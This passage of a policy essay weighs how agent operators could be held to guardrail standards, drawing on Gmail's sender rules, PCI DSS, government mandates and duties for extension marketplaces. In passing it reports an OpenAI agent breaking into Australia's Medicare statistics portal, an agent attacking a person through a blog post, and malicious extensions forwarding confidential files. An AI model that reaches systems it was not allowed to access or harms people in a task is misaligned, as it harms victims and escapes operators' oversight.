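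In October 2023, Google and Yahoo announced that bulk senders would have to use all three from February 2024. Google's rule covered anyone sending 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Google later reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024, a drop of 265 billion.

Besides authenticating their mail, the rule required bulk senders to make unsubscribing easy and keep the share of messages that users reported as spam below 0.3%. A spammer can authenticate mail too, but the complaints then count against the spammer's domain, which Google can block.

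A similar system could work for agents without anyone inspecting how they work internally. Sites could require a signature, count each operator's page loads and disputed orders, and cut off operators above a threshold. If Errand's agents placed 10,000 orders and customers disputed 40 of them, its dispute rate would be 0.4%, and a site with a 0.3% limit could slow it down or refuse it. Errand would then have a financial reason to fix the cause of the disputes.

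Gmail can reject unauthenticated bulk mail because every honest bulk sender can authenticate, but a website that rejected every unsigned visit would turn away human visitors too.

Google and Yahoo also handle so much personal email that senders couldn't ignore them. No company has that position on the web. Cloudflare comes closest, with more than 20% of sites, and if all of them demanded a standard, f would be at least 0.2. For Errand, that would easily be enough to make a 10-cent signature worthwhile, but well short of the 45% needed for $9 guardrails.

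### How card networks imposed security rules

In December 2004, Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB combined their security rules for shops into one standard, PCI DSS. It includes rules on encrypting card numbers and restricting who can see them. The card networks didn't need a law to enforce it, because a shop that accepts cards has a contract with a bank, and the bank has one with the card network. The network can fine the bank, and the bank can pass the fine on to the shop.

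The standard alone didn't produce quick compliance. In December 2006, Visa offered banks $20 million in incentives and threatened to fine them up to $25,000 a month for each large merchant that missed a deadline in 2007. By the end of that year, more than three-quarters of its largest US merchants had shown that they complied.

Companies that complied with the standard could still be breached. Target passed its assessment in September 2013, and within three months thieves had stolen about 40 million card numbers from it. Companies also lapsed between audits. Verizon, which assesses companies against the standard, found that the share in full compliance at an interim check fell from 55.4% in 2016 to 27.9% in 2019.

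The card networks could write similar terms for agents into their contracts with payment companies such as Stripe. Their rules would probably cover stolen credentials and unauthorised purchases, because those cost banks and merchants money. Visa loses nothing when the teacher's agent loads a page 1,008 times or holds six rooms that it can cancel for free. Few agent requests reach a checkout page, where card rules would apply.

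### What a government mandate would add

Both precedents worked because a powerful company was losing money or annoying its own users. When the loss falls on a traveller who never learns why the room was taken, no company has much reason to impose a rule, so the rule may have to come from law.

A mandate also removes the price advantage of being careless. If every operator has to spend the $9, Errand can charge $29 without worrying that a rival will offer the same thing for $20. This assumes the government can find the operators. A law is easy to enforce against Meta and much harder against an anonymous person running OpenClaw. A voluntary standard wouldn't reach that person either.

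The main arguments for leaving guardrail standards to the market are that it moves faster than legislation and that lawmakers might choose a bad standard. Poppy went from its announcement to version 1.0 in 38 days, so a law requiring its first draft would have been out of date before anyone could comply. By comparison, evaluating one agent's registration under the draft AI AGENT Act could take 180 days.

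Laws would do better to set outcomes, such as limits on load, deadlines for reporting incidents and rules for keeping records, and leave the file formats to engineers. Lawmakers would still have to choose the limits, and could get them wrong. A limit of one page load an hour would be fine for a guesthouse's website but would make an agent useless for buying concert tickets.

### Australia before and after the Medicare breach

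Australia had chosen a mostly voluntary approach before OpenAI's agent broke into the country's Medicare statistics portal. The government's *Guidance for AI Adoption*, from October 2025, recommends six practices to organisations that use AI, including deciding who is accountable, testing and monitoring systems, and keeping humans in control. That December, the government chose in its national AI plan to rely on existing laws and a new safety institute instead of the mandatory guardrails it had proposed for high-risk AI in 2024.

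Unlike most of the technical standards, the guidance covers conduct. Reid and colleagues' report for the government gives more specific advice on controlling groups of agents, but both are voluntary. Customers and websites couldn't have enforced them in this case, because OpenAI's internal agent had no subscribers to lose and wasn't seeking access to the portal as anyone's representative.

A reporting deadline is an obvious option for the government's rapid review of the breach. If OpenAI had been required to notify victims within 72 hours of documenting a breach, Services Australia would have heard by August 15, 26 days before OpenAI emailed it. The deadline wouldn't have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach. Shortening that delay would require a law that makes operators monitor their agents as they run.

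### Duties for extension marketplaces

Governments could also regulate the marketplaces that sell extensions for agents. In early February 2026, the malware-scanning service VirusTotal reported finding hundreds of malicious extensions in a public marketplace. Bouzoukas gives the example of a finance team whose agent installs an extension for reconciling invoices. A week later, it turns out that the extension has forwarded a confidential attachment, and the marketplace can't identify the extension's publisher or determine whether disabling the extension will stop it.

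Bouzoukas proposes that marketplaces should at least:

- verify each publisher and track every version
- explain in plain language what an extension can access, and grant only what it needs
- restrict risky actions by default
- give users a readable history of what ran and what it changed
- be able to disable an extension quickly, so that it really stops
- remove abusive extensions within a stated time and tell affected users.

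Marketplaces would also publish the share of extensions that meet the first two duties and the time taken to disable a bad one, and would support these figures with records that an independent reviewer could sample. Consumer-protection agencies could enforce the duties, and public bodies could write them into their purchasing contracts without waiting for new legislation.

This is one of the more practical proposals, since a marketplace is far easier to find than thousands of people running agents at home. The marketplace would pay for the work, and users would gain most. But stopping an extension could be difficult. Once the teacher has copied a skill to her laptop, the marketplace can delete its listing but can't switch off her copy unless OpenClaw regularly checks for withdrawn skills. The last duty also leaves out people who don't use the marketplace, like the finance team's suppliers.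 If a malicious extension leaks a supplier's bank details, the supplier might not hear about it.

### Would the rules entrench large companies?

Bouzoukas accepts that minimum standards can protect incumbents if compliance turns into a proprietary badge, but argues that small marketplaces could meet these basic duties. Poppy is also free under an open-source licence.

Neely (2026), in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol*, is less reassured by openness. He expects the money to go to whoever runs discovery, sees the sessions and sets the default permissions, since most customers will accept the defaults. Sierra, for instance, sells the kind of company agent that Poppy lets a business put in front of visiting agents. Neely suggests that businesses ask who governs the standard and whether an uncertified agent can still reach them.

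That last question matters most to small operators. A standard based on documentation would suit the large companies that already publish the most about safety. If sites then refused everyone else, a careful newcomer could lose access because it lacked the paperwork.

One way to reduce this problem is a volume threshold like the one in Google's email rule, whose strictest requirements start at 5,000 messages a day. It would spare a hobbyist whose agent books two trips a year. But spam does most of its damage through volume, whereas one agent attacked Scott Shambaugh with a single blog post. An exemption for small operators would have to depend on what their agents can do as well as how often they do it. It would cover an agent that can only compare hotel prices, but not one that can publish under an invented name.
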